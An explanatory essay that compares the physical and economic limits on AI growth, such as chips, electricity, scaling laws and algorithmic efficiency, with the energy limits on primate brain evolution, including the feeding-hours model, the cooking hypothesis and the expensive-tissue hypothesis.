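# Physical and economic limits on AI growth, compared with the limits on brain evolution

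## What it means for a resource to limit intelligence

Brains and AI systems both need a steady supply of energy, and both are made of parts that take resources to build. If the energy or the parts run short, growth slows. Biologists use this idea to explain why most animals have small brains. Engineers and economists now apply it to AI, because AI companies buy electricity and specialised computer chips on an industrial scale.

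Gorillas can grow to three times the size of humans (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, 2012), but their brains are only about a third the size of human brains (Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*, 2013). The leading explanation is that an ape on a raw food diet cannot eat enough in a day to fuel both a huge body and a huge number of brain cells. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the calculation behind this explanation, specifically how it relates an animal's size to the food energy it gathers in an hour. If energy did limit ape brains, could a similar shortage stop AI from growing?

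What it means for a resource to limit intelligence depends a lot on the kind of shortage, and a few ideas from economics and computing help distinguish the kinds.

### Binding constraints

Suppose a company has a data centre with 1,000 AI chips that each draw one kilowatt, and a grid connection that delivers 600 kilowatts. The company can run only 600 chips, even if it buys another 1,000. Electricity is the binding constraint here, meaning the scarce input that limits output at a given time, so adding more of other inputs changes little.

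If the company keeps its 1,000 chips and enlarges the connection to 1,500 kilowatts, all the chips run and 500 kilowatts go unused. Chips are now the binding constraint. The company raised its power supply by 150% but got only about 67% more computing, because it ran out of chips to power. Similarly, extra nitrogen fertiliser doesn't help a crop that lacks phosphorus.

Real inputs are seldom needed in proportions as fixed as those of the chips and kilowatts in this example. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models while varying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training text. When they increased one and held the other fixed, the models kept improving for a while, but by less and less. To avoid that penalty, a developer who makes a model eight times larger needs roughly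 five times as much text. So an input can become limiting gradually, and two inputs can both be partly limiting at the same time.

High spending on a resource is poor evidence that the resource is what limits growth. A company may spend most of its money on chips but be held back by the wait for a power line.

### Hard limits, budget limits and lags

Physics sets some hard limits, which no amount of money can remove. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, whether in a whale's nerves or in a cable between two data centres.

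Most of the limits that matter in practice are tighter than that, because an animal or a company runs out of resources long before it reaches a physical limit. For example, a neuron, a cell that carries signals in the brain, could in theory fire and pass on information about 500 times a second, but the average rate is about four times a second. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* reports an explanation from the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey, who argues that evolution favoured brains that send the most information per unit of energy. By that standard the best rate is under ten times a second. Human neurons therefore work far below their ceiling because of a budget limit, the amount of energy the body can supply. A richer diet loosens a budget limit for an animal, and a cheaper chip or a bigger investor does so for a company.

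A lag is another kind of limit, in which the resource is affordable and physically possible but nobody has built it yet. Demand for AI output has lately outgrown supply. *AI scaling*, a collection of trends from the research group Epoch AI, gives a sense of how fast supply can respond. It reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, the computing power sold each quarter takes about two and a half years to grow tenfold. A rich company can outbid its rivals for this year's chips, but the industry as a whole cannot buy more chips than the factories have made.

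A rough way to tell these limits apart is to ask whether more money or more time would relieve them. Money relieves a budget limit almost immediately and a lag only after a wait. Neither money nor time relieves a hard limit. The test is rough because one resource can impose more than one kind of limit. Electricity is a budget limit when a company's monthly bill restricts how much it can use, and a lag when the company can pay for a new power plant but construction takes years.

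The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to use a shortage to control AI. A government that relies on a lag in supply can only delay AI, and the length of the delay depends on how fast other people build. A budget limit may hold back small companies for a long time but hardly affect rich ones.

### Units for brains and machines

Biologists usually measure food energy in kilocalories, while engineers measure electrical power in watts. A watt is one joule per second, and one watt for a day is about 20.6 kilocalories. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Herculano-Houzel estimates that each billion uses about 6 kilocalories a day. That gives 516 kilocalories a day for the whole brain, or 25 watts.

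The power use of data centres is measured in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions of watts). One gigawatt would power 40 million human brains. This compares only energy use, not how much useful thinking brains and data centres do with that energy.

The basic unit of a computer's work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers rate a chip by how many FLOP it performs per second. An AI model's training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day. Most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a company figure discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 11,600 machines of that speed running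 nonstop for 100 days.

### The cost of building and the cost of running

A mind costs something to build and something more to keep going, and a shortage can bite on either.

In humans, the energy needs of growing a brain and running it overlap, since a child uses its brain while it is still growing. Biologists usually compare the brain's energy use with the basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at rest. A newborn's brain takes roughly 87% of it, a five-year-old's 44% and an adult's 20 to 25%, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Estimates for childhood vary, and *From fossils to mind* gives more than 60% for the period when connections between neurons form fastest. These shares combine growth and upkeep, and they are high partly because a baby has a large brain for its body. Even so, the brain's energy needs are clearly hardest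 to meet early in life, before the child can find its own food.

An adult brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate. Concentrating on a difficult task raises its energy use by only about 5% over rest, according to research described in Quanta Magazine. An animal that evolves a bigger brain therefore has to supply it with energy all day, even when it has no problem to solve.

For an AI model, the building stage is training and the running stage is inference, when the finished model answers requests. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the amount of arithmetic in both stages. Processing one token with a model of N parameters takes about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training also requires a second pass to calculate how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice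 as many operations as the first. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or about 6 × N × D for D tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and answering takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Inference therefore matches the computation used in training once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens for its users, three times the number it trained on. This factor of three holds for any size of model, as long as these approximations do. A model that few people use may never process that many tokens. For a popular model, inference can use more computation than training, and then a shortage of computing leads to slow service or rationed access, even though the company has enough to train the model.

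Developers can also trade training compute against the compute needed for each answer. If they halve the number of parameters and double the training text, 6 × N × D stays the same while the compute needed for each answer halves. The smaller model may be slightly worse than the best one the same training compute could produce, but developers commonly accept this because they expect to run the model many times.

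A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Animals have no equivalent, because each one has to grow its own brain.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss reflects how badly it predicts the next token, and is the usual measure of how well it has learned from its training text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss for this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average of such numbers over a long stretch of text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

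Scaling laws describe how loss falls predictably as training compute grows. Each further drop of the same size takes more additional compute than the last.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of the law as L = L₀ + A / C^α, where L is the loss and C is the compute. L₀ is a floor that the loss cannot go below with any amount of compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, and it is small in language models. Kaplan and colleagues found a value of about 0.05, using a version of the formula without a floor. With that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, along with enough text and a model of the right size to use it.

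These laws summarise experiments, and nobody has derived them from physics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that they could fail at scales nobody has tried. A smooth fall in loss also need not bring an equally smooth rise in usefulness. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

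So slowly falling loss does not by itself mean that AI progress is slowing. Loss can also fall quickly from one year to the next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Developers changed both compute and methods over those years, whereas a scaling law describes what happens when compute grows and methods stay the same. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead of time, which would help to separate the effects of compute and methods.

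### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. These improvements are usually called gains in algorithmic efficiency, although the name is a little misleading because much of the improvement may come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute required for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Because that range is so wide, it is very uncertain how long any limit on hardware would matter.

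Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as those of the reference year, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer using the older methods would have needed that many operations to train an equally capable model.

A shortage of chips or electricity restricts only the physical part of effective compute. If a government froze the world's supply of AI chips and algorithmic efficiency then tripled, the effective compute available for training would triple too. This is the main reason a hardware shortage might slow AI without stopping it.

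The multiplication is a simplification, though, because the same improvement can raise efficiency by different factors at different scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If many improvements behave like this, developers need more hardware to get their full benefit, so a limit on chips would also reduce the gains from better methods. The experiment used very small models by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends.

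## The energy cost of neurons and the limit on ape brains

### Where a brain's energy goes

A brain uses most of its energy to move charged atoms, or ions, across the membranes of its cells. A resting neuron has few sodium ions inside and many outside, which keeps a voltage across the membrane. When the neuron fires, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. The resulting pulse of voltage, the action potential, travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can trigger the release of glutamate, a chemical that opens channels in the receiving neuron and lets sodium in. Molecular pumps then push the sodium out of both neurons, using one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells make from glucose and oxygen, for every three ions.

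Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, added up this energy use for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of their synapses. They estimated how many ions cross the membrane at each step and how much ATP the pumps need to send them back. For a neuron that fires four times a second, the total was about 3.3 billion ATP molecules a second. Action potentials accounted for 47% of this and the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons for 34%. Maintaining the resting voltage took another 13%, because some sodium leaks in even when a neuron isn't firing.

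The 2001 budget assumed that an action potential lets in four times the theoretical minimum of sodium, as it does in the squid's giant nerve fibre. Later recordings from mammals showed that it lets in only about 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the shares with the lower figure. Action potentials fell to 21% of the signalling budget, while the receiving side of synapses rose to 50% and maintaining the resting voltage rose to 20%.

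Neither budget includes upkeep, such as replacing worn-out proteins. Upkeep uses about a quarter of the energy in rodent grey matter and perhaps half in the whole brain. Even with upkeep added, the 2012 total is somewhat lower than measurements in rats. Howarth and colleagues think this is most likely because the energy used for upkeep is not well known.

A neuron uses energy even when silent and uses more when it fires, so some ways of representing information take much less energy than others. Suppose a brain has to distinguish 100 situations. It could have 100 neurons and fire a different one for each situation. If R is the energy a neuron uses at rest and A is the extra energy it uses when firing, the total is 100R + A. But 15 neurons form 105 different pairs, so a brain that fires two at a time could distinguish all 100 situations with 15 neurons, using 15R + 2A. When A equals R, the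 second scheme uses about a sixth as much energy as the first. Attwell and Laughlin used calculations like this to predict that no more than about 15% of neurons should be active at once.

### Why hard thinking costs little extra

Although signalling takes so much of the energy in grey matter, concentration adds only about 5% to the brain's energy use, because a resting brain is already signalling busily. It keeps track of body temperature, blood sugar and heart rate, and it goes over memories and plans. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), the review behind the 5% figure, also reports that when someone starts a task, energy use rises in the regions the task needs and falls in a network that is most active during rest, which partly offsets the rise.

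Anaesthesia gives a better idea of how much energy the brain's ongoing activity uses. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) cites measurements in which the brain's use of glucose or oxygen fell by about 45% as people lost consciousness. An animal can't function while unconscious, so it could save much energy only by having a smaller brain.

### A nearly constant cost per neuron

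Biologists had generally expected larger brains to have larger neurons, and larger neurons to use more energy each. Herculano-Houzel tested this in three rodent and three primate species, the ones for which she had both neuron counts and measurements of glucose use in awake animals.

The glucose measurements came from earlier studies, in which researchers injected a radioactive substance resembling glucose. Cells take it up but cannot fully break it down, so the radioactivity that builds up shows how fast the tissue consumes glucose. To count neurons, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue in detergent, leaving an even suspension of cell nuclei. They counted the nuclei in small samples and used a stain that marks only neurons to find what share came from neurons. Multiplying glucose use per gram by brain mass and dividing by the number of neurons gives the average glucose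 use per neuron.

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Glucose per gram (µmol/min) | Glucose per neuron (10⁻⁹ µmol/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 1.80 | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 5.55 | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.44 |

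The number of neurons varies more than a thousandfold across these species, but glucose use per neuron varies only by a factor of 1.4 and shows no trend with brain size. Each neuron uses an average of 5.79 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles of glucose a minute. At that rate, 86 billion neurons use about 498 micromoles a minute, or 129 grams a day. At 4 kilocalories per gram, that is 516 kilocalories a day (25 watts), or 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons.

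This total may be too high. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the human brain uses about 17 watts, which fits better with the usual estimate that it accounts for 20% of the basal metabolic rate. A 70 kg adult uses roughly 1,700 kilocalories a day at rest, and 20% of that is 340 kilocalories a day, or 16 watts.

The constant energy use per neuron is also an average over very different neurons. A neuron in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that contains about 80% of its neurons. The average stays steady across species because mammals have fairly similar proportions of the two types. A species that added neurons only to its cortex would use much more energy per neuron.

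Primate brains grow by adding neurons of roughly the same size, so a primate brain with twice the mass has about twice the neurons and needs about twice the energy. The rest of the body needs less energy per kilogram as it gets larger, but the brain needs about the same amount.

### The feeding-hours model

How much of a problem this is depends on how fast an animal can eat. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel compared what a primate's body and brain need each day with what it can gather. Let M be its body mass in kilograms, N its number of brain neurons in billions, and H the hours it spends feeding each day. Their model has three parts, all in kilocalories a day:

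- Body cost = 70 × M^0.75
- Brain cost = 6 × N
- Food intake = 25.35 × M^0.526 × H

The formula for the body's energy cost is Kleiber's law, a long-established rule for how resting energy use grows with body mass in mammals. Strictly, M in this formula excludes the brain, but that makes little difference. The brain's energy cost comes from the 2011 work.

The food intake formula is the least secure part, because nobody measured how much the animals ate. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel assumed that each of 11 monkey and ape species, from the marmoset to the gorilla, eats just enough to meet the energy needs predicted by Kleiber's law. They divided those needs by the hours that field researchers had seen each species spend feeding. The results ranged from about 9 kilocalories an hour for the owl monkey to 335 for the gorilla, and the formula is the curve that best fits them.

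The limit comes from the difference between the two exponents. If a primate's body mass doubles, its body needs 68% more energy but its intake per hour rises by only 44%, so it has to eat for longer. Gorillas eat for an average of nearly 8 hours a day and sometimes about 10. At 10 hours a day, the heaviest body a primate could feed is 313 kg, even if its brain used no energy. At 8 hours, it is about 116 kg.

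To find how many neurons a primate can support, set its intake equal to its costs and solve for N:

N = (25.35 × M^0.526 × H − 70 × M^0.75) / 6

For a fixed number of feeding hours per day, the number of neurons a primate can support first rises with body mass and then falls, because very small primates gather too little food to support many neurons and very large ones use almost all their food energy on their bodies. A primate that feeds for 8 hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs about 24 kg. At 10 hours, the maximum is 113 billion neurons with a body of 64 kg.

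For example, a gorilla that weighs 124.7 kg and has 33.4 billion neurons needs 2,612 kilocalories a day for its body and 200 for its brain, a total of 2,812. It gathers 321 kilocalories an hour, so it needs to feed for 8.8 hours a day. With a human's 86 billion neurons, it would need another 316 kilocalories a day, or about one more hour of feeding. For its brain to make up 2% of its body mass, as a human's does, it would need 122 billion extra neurons and more than two extra hours of feeding a day.

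The same calculation for a 70 kg human gives 1,694 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. On an ape's raw diet, that person would gather 237 kilocalories an hour and so would have to eat for 9.3 hours a day. The table includes extinct hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, with neuron numbers estimated from skull size.

| Species | Feeding hours the model requires on raw food | Observed hours |
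|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | about 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Orangutan | about 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Gorilla | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, *Paranthropus boisei*, *Homo habilis* | 7.3 to 7.5 | |
| *Homo erectus* | more than 8 | |
| *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals, modern humans | more than 9 | |

The close match for chimpanzees and orangutans is weaker evidence than it looks. The intake formula uses the observed feeding hours of living primates, so the model is bound to produce similar hours. The human figure, by contrast, is a prediction, but it is sensitive to the inputs. If the human brain uses 17 watts and energy use per neuron is lower by the same proportion in gorillas, the model requires 8.6 hours of feeding for both species.

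The model may also count part of the brain's energy use twice, because Kleiber's law describes whole animals, brains included, and the model then adds the brain's energy use separately. This hardly matters for a gorilla but matters a lot for a human. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, humans do not have a raised resting metabolic rate despite their large brains. If so, a 70 kg human's total resting needs are about 1,694 kilocalories, which an ape's diet would supply in 7.2 hours of eating. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel respond to this kind of objection by saying that they have probably underestimated real needs, since Kleiber's law leaves out physical activity. But they inferred intake per hour from the same resting needs, so allowing for activity would raise their estimates of both energy needs and intake per hour.

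Field observations give more direct evidence that apes have little energy to spare. Gorillas that lose feeding time to heavy rain make up for it by resting less. When fruit is scarce, female orangutans take in about 1,800 kilocalories a day and lose weight. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's 30 billion neurons use 180 of those kilocalories, so doubling the number of neurons would require another 180 from an animal that is already losing weight.

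### The cooking hypothesis

*Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago and had an estimated 62 billion neurons, almost twice as many as a gorilla. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argue that it could not have supported that many neurons on raw food, and that cooking made them possible. Cooked food is softer, quicker to chew and easier to digest, so it provides more energy per hour of eating. Cooking would also have freed much of the day for hunting, toolmaking and social life, in which a larger brain would be more useful. The primatologist Richard Wrangham had already proposed that cooking enabled brain growth, and the model seemed to supply the numbers his proposal lacked.

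Karin Isler, who studies brain evolution at the University of Zurich, was unconvinced that apes evolved large bodies at the expense of larger brains. That claim rests mainly on gorillas, since females of the other great ape species are smaller than human women. Gorillas also eat a lot of leaves, which provide few calories per hour of feeding. As Isler told National Geographic in *Q: Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, this poor diet might explain gorillas' long feeding hours and modest brain size without any general rule about primates. A hominin that ate more animal protein and fat would have avoided that limit without fire.

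Cornélio and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, built a rival model of the same problem. They kept the estimate that a billion neurons use 6 kilocalories a day, but raised the estimate of the body's energy use by nearly half to allow for moderate activity. They also assumed that intake per hour depends on diet and skill rather than body mass. By their equation, a 70 kg human needs about 2,970 kilocalories a day. Getting that much takes about 6 hours at 500 kilocalories an hour, but nearly 12 hours at 250, which is close to the ape rate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast early humans could get energy from raw food.

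Cornélio and colleagues cite as evidence living hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari and Tanzania, who forage for 3 to 5 hours a day and obtain 2,140 to 3,000 kilocalories, or roughly 430 to 1,000 kilocalories an hour. This shows that humans can greatly exceed the ape rate. But these people cook and have far better tools than *Homo erectus* had, so their results can't show that anyone exceeded it on raw food.

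The rival model also lets an ape gain far more neurons by losing body mass. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a 110 kg gorilla could shrink to 100 kg and support 60 billion neurons, assuming it still found as much food. If its food intake fell with body mass, as in the 2012 model, losing 10 kg would free enough energy for only about 10 billion extra neurons. Both models imply a tradeoff between body and brain, but its severity depends on how food intake changes with body mass, which neither side has tested directly.

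### Fire, raw meat and stone tools

If cooking started the growth of the brain, hominins must have controlled fire by the time of *Homo erectus*. Cornélio and colleagues reviewed the archaeological record in 2016 and found no good evidence of controlled fire that early. Two South African caves contain burned bones from 1 to 1.2 million years ago, but the link to human activity is unclear. The oldest site they rate as strong evidence is Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, which has hearths from about 790,000 years ago. Fire use became common only in about the last 400,000 years. Yet skulls from Kenya show that *Homo erectus* already had a brain of about 850 to 900 cubic centimetres by 1.6 million years ago, compared with 375 to 550 in *Australopithecus afarensis*.

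The cooking hypothesis requires fires throughout the roughly 800,000 years between the growth in brain size and the first clear hearths. The lack of evidence for these fires is not conclusive, since traces of small campfires rarely last a million years, but a later role for cooking fits the dates better. In her 2011 paper, Herculano-Houzel suggested that fire helped with the increase in neurons between *Homo erectus* and modern humans, much of which could have come after the hearths in Israel.

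Cornélio and colleagues also plotted brain volume against time and found a steady rise over four million years, with no jump when evidence of fire appears. That plot is less persuasive, because for most species it places the largest known brain at the earliest possible date, which can make large brains look older than they are.

They then tested whether cooked meat provides more energy. For four days they fed adult mice either raw beef or beef roasted for 15 minutes. Both groups lost about two grams on the first day and then held their weight. The mice on cooked meat ate more, so raw meat seemed to provide at least as much energy per gram, perhaps because roasting removes fat. An earlier experiment by Carmody and colleagues had found the opposite, that mice benefited when their meat and tubers were cooked.

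The new result weakens the claim that cooking adds calories to meat, but the experiment did not test two other possible benefits of cooking. The mice ate no tubers, whose starch may be harder to digest raw. The experiment also measured energy per gram of food, whereas the feeding-hours model depends on energy per hour. Even if roasting adds no calories, it could help a hominin by reducing the hours it spends chewing.

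Stone tools could have saved chewing time too. Hominins were eating meat more than two million years ago, and cut marks on bones show they butchered animals with stone tools. Zink and Lieberman found in experiments that processing meat and tubers with simple stone tools reduces the number of chews and the force they require. Cornélio and colleagues think such tools, along with meat and seeds, explain the early growth of the brain better than fire does. Wrangham doubts that raw animal foods would have been enough, but National Geographic reports that he also wanted more research, including estimates of how quickly primates can digest them.

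### If the cooking claim fails

The estimate of energy use per neuron comes from glucose measurements and cell counts, so it does not depend on when hominins mastered fire. The hungry orangutans are evidence of a tight energy budget whether or not the feeding-hours model is right. Cornélio and colleagues accept that energy intake probably influenced human evolution, but they reject a strict trade-off between body and brain size, and the idea that cooking was the only way to overcome the energy limit.

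The required improvement is modest by either side's estimate. Using the 2012 model's figures for energy use, a 70 kg human who eats for 5 hours a day has to take in about 440 kilocalories an hour, a little less than twice the ape rate. Meat, pounded tubers and cooked food could each have supplied part of that increase, at different times. The limit on ape brains is therefore best understood as a limit on the energy budget, which a species can loosen by getting more energy from each hour of feeding or by using less on its gut, its muscles or walking.

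## Tradeoffs between brains, movement, digestion and birth

Biologists have studied whether animals could free up energy for a larger brain by spending less on muscle, fat and guts, or by having fewer offspring. They have found several such savings, but seldom the same ones in every group of animals.

### Flight muscle and body fat

Flying takes a lot of power, so birds are good animals for studying competition between brains and movement. The pectoral muscles that drive the wings make up 18% of a bird's body mass on average. Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik reported in *Costs of encephalization* (2006) that birds with large pectoral muscles tend to have small brains. They found no link between brain mass and basal metabolic rate, so large-brained birds did not seem to burn more energy overall.

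The two biologists later repeated the analysis for their review *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* (2014), with 194 data points and a better correction for body size, and the relationship held. This is a little puzzling because muscle uses little energy at rest. Brain tissue uses about 22 times as much as the same weight of muscle, according to Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*. Isler and van Schaik suggest that the conflict arises when the muscles work hardest, at takeoff or on a long migration, while the brain still needs its constant supply. Migratory birds do tend to have smaller brains than birds that stay in one place. But they also avoid winters when food is scarce and a clever bird might have an advantage, so the energy needed for flight may not fully explain their smaller brains.

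In mammals, by contrast, species with more capacity for exercise tend to have larger brains after correcting for body size. Raichlen and Gordon (2011) found this in *Relationship between Exercise Capacity and Brain Size in Mammals* by comparing brain size with the highest rate at which each species can use oxygen during exercise. Strong muscles therefore don't always rule out a large brain, and the tradeoff in birds may be specific to flight.

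Body fat is a better candidate for a tradeoff with brain size in mammals. In *Energetics and the Evolution of Human Brain Size*, Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) compared the brains and organs of 100 mammal species and found that those with more fat tend to have smaller brains. Fat and brains both protect an animal from hunger, fat by storing energy for lean seasons and brains by helping it find food that others miss. Fat tissue uses little energy, but carrying it makes movement take more energy and slows the animal's escape from predators.

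Isler and van Schaik think an animal can combine the two defences, a large brain and ample body fat, only where carrying extra weight takes little energy, as in water and perhaps when walking on two legs. Humans have both large brains and more body fat than other apes. The evidence for this tradeoff is fairly weak, though, because the correlation was a side result of a study designed to test something else, and Isler and van Schaik say it needs checking in an independent sample.

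### What efficient walking saved

The cost of transport is the energy an animal uses to move one kilogram of its body one metre. Sockol, Raichlen and Pontzer (2007), in *Chimpanzee locomotor energetics and the origin of human bipedalism*, measured it in adult chimpanzees and humans. For the chimpanzees as a group, the cost of transport was about the same walking on two legs as on four. For human walking, it was about 75% lower.

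Much of the energy humans save when walking therefore comes from the shape of their legs and the way their legs move, not just from standing upright. *The work to swing limbs in humans versus chimpanzees* (Luciano, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that humans do about 60% less work than chimpanzees to move their limbs relative to the rest of the body. Human limbs have their mass distributed differently, and humans take fewer strides per minute.

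This saving could have supplied much of the energy for a larger brain. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, going from an orangutan's 30 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion takes another 336 kilocalories a day. If human walking uses 2 joules per kilogram per metre and ape walking uses four times as much, a 50 kg ape that walks 3 km a day uses 287 kilocalories doing so. With a human gait it would use 72, which frees 215 kilocalories, or nearly two thirds of what the extra neurons need.

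The saving depends heavily on the figure used for apes. The usual formula for mammals gives only about 3 joules per kilogram per metre for an animal the size of a bonobo, which reduces the saving to 36 kilocalories. Druelle, Guéry and Narat (2026), in *Energy expenditure of bonobos across their locomotor repertoire*, estimate 10 to 12 joules, which would raise the saving to more than 280 kilocalories. They calculated this with a model, using three-dimensional film of bonobos moving, and did not measure oxygen use.

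A bigger problem with the idea is that humans came to walk much farther than 3 km a day. Hunter-gatherers in the tropics often cover more than 10 km, according to *Why Do Humans Exercise?* (2026). At 2 joules per kilogram per metre, a 50 kg person uses 239 kilocalories to walk 10 km, not much less than the ape uses to walk 3 km. So humans seem to have used most of the energy they saved to travel farther. That could still have helped the brain indirectly, if a larger range brought in more meat and other rich food.

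The fossil record also shows upright walking well before much brain growth. *Australopithecus afarensis* walked on two legs more than three million years ago with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Isler and van Schaik date the more efficient human style of walking to about 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* was well established and brains were growing. Upright posture alone clearly didn't produce a larger brain, but more efficient walking may have made it easier to meet a larger brain's energy needs.

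### The expensive-tissue hypothesis

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995) that the human gut uses less energy, which offsets the energy used by the large brain. They reasoned that some organ must use less because the brain does not raise the human resting metabolic rate above that of a typical mammal.

"The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis" (Aiello and Wheeler, 1995) estimates the expected mass of each organ that uses a lot of energy in an average 65 kg primate, and compares it with the mass of the same organ in a 65 kg human. It then multiplies each difference in mass by the power per kilogram that the tissue uses at rest, for example 11.2 watts for the brain and 12.2 watts for the gut.

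| Organ | Expected mass (kg) | Human mass (kg) | Change in energy use (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 0.45 | 1.30 | +9.5 |
| Gut | 1.88 | 1.10 | −9.5 |
| Liver | 1.56 | 1.40 | −2.0 |
| Heart | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.6 |
| Kidneys | 0.24 | 0.30 | +1.4 |
| Total | 4.45 | 4.40 | −1.2 |

The human brain is 0.85 kg heavier than expected and the gut is 0.78 kg lighter. The energy saved by the smaller gut almost exactly offsets the extra energy used by the larger brain. Aiello and Wheeler argued that a smaller gut became possible when hominins switched to food that was easier to digest, such as meat and, later, cooked food.

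The match is striking, but it comes from one species. Humans are unusual in many ways, and a better diet could have led to a smaller gut whatever happened to the brain. Aiello and Wheeler also reported that brains and guts vary in opposite directions across 18 species of monkeys and apes, though they recognised that their method for this comparison was not ideal.

In 2011, Navarrete and her colleagues tested the hypothesis more widely, using 191 specimens from 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. They found no tendency for large-brained mammals to have small guts, either in mammals as a whole or within primates. Earlier studies of bats and birds had also found no clear tradeoff, although food passes through flying animals so quickly that their digestion may work differently.

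Some other animals do fit the hypothesis. When researchers bred guppies for larger brains, the fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. A breeding experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison between species, because the researchers changed brain size themselves. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports the same tradeoff among the cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika, and a study of 30 species of frogs and toads found it too.

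The 2011 test therefore refutes the hypothesis as a general rule for mammals, but it can't rule out a tradeoff that happened once, in human ancestors, because a pattern across 100 species is weak evidence about a single lineage. Isler and van Schaik accept that the idea may still explain part of the difference between humans and great apes. They point out that settling the question would require detailed measurements of great apes' organs, muscle and fat, which were not available when they wrote.

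### The pelvis and the timing of birth

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, so birth can limit brain size even when food is plentiful. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this the obstetrical dilemma. Efficient walking on two legs favours a short distance between the hip joints and the base of the spine, while a large-headed baby needs a wide birth canal. Washburn argued that evolution settled the conflict by moving birth to an earlier stage of development, which is why human babies are so helpless.

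Human newborns have much of their brain growth ahead of them. *Take it to the limit* (2023) gives their brain size as 28% of the mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. The percentage is low mainly because adult human brains are so large, not because pregnancy is short or babies are small. If an adult human brain is three times the size of an adult ape's, a human newborn's brain is already 84% the size of the adult ape's. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023), which defends a version of Washburn's argument, accepts that human pregnancy lasts about as long as expected for a primate of human size. Human newborns also weigh about twice as much as newborn great apes.

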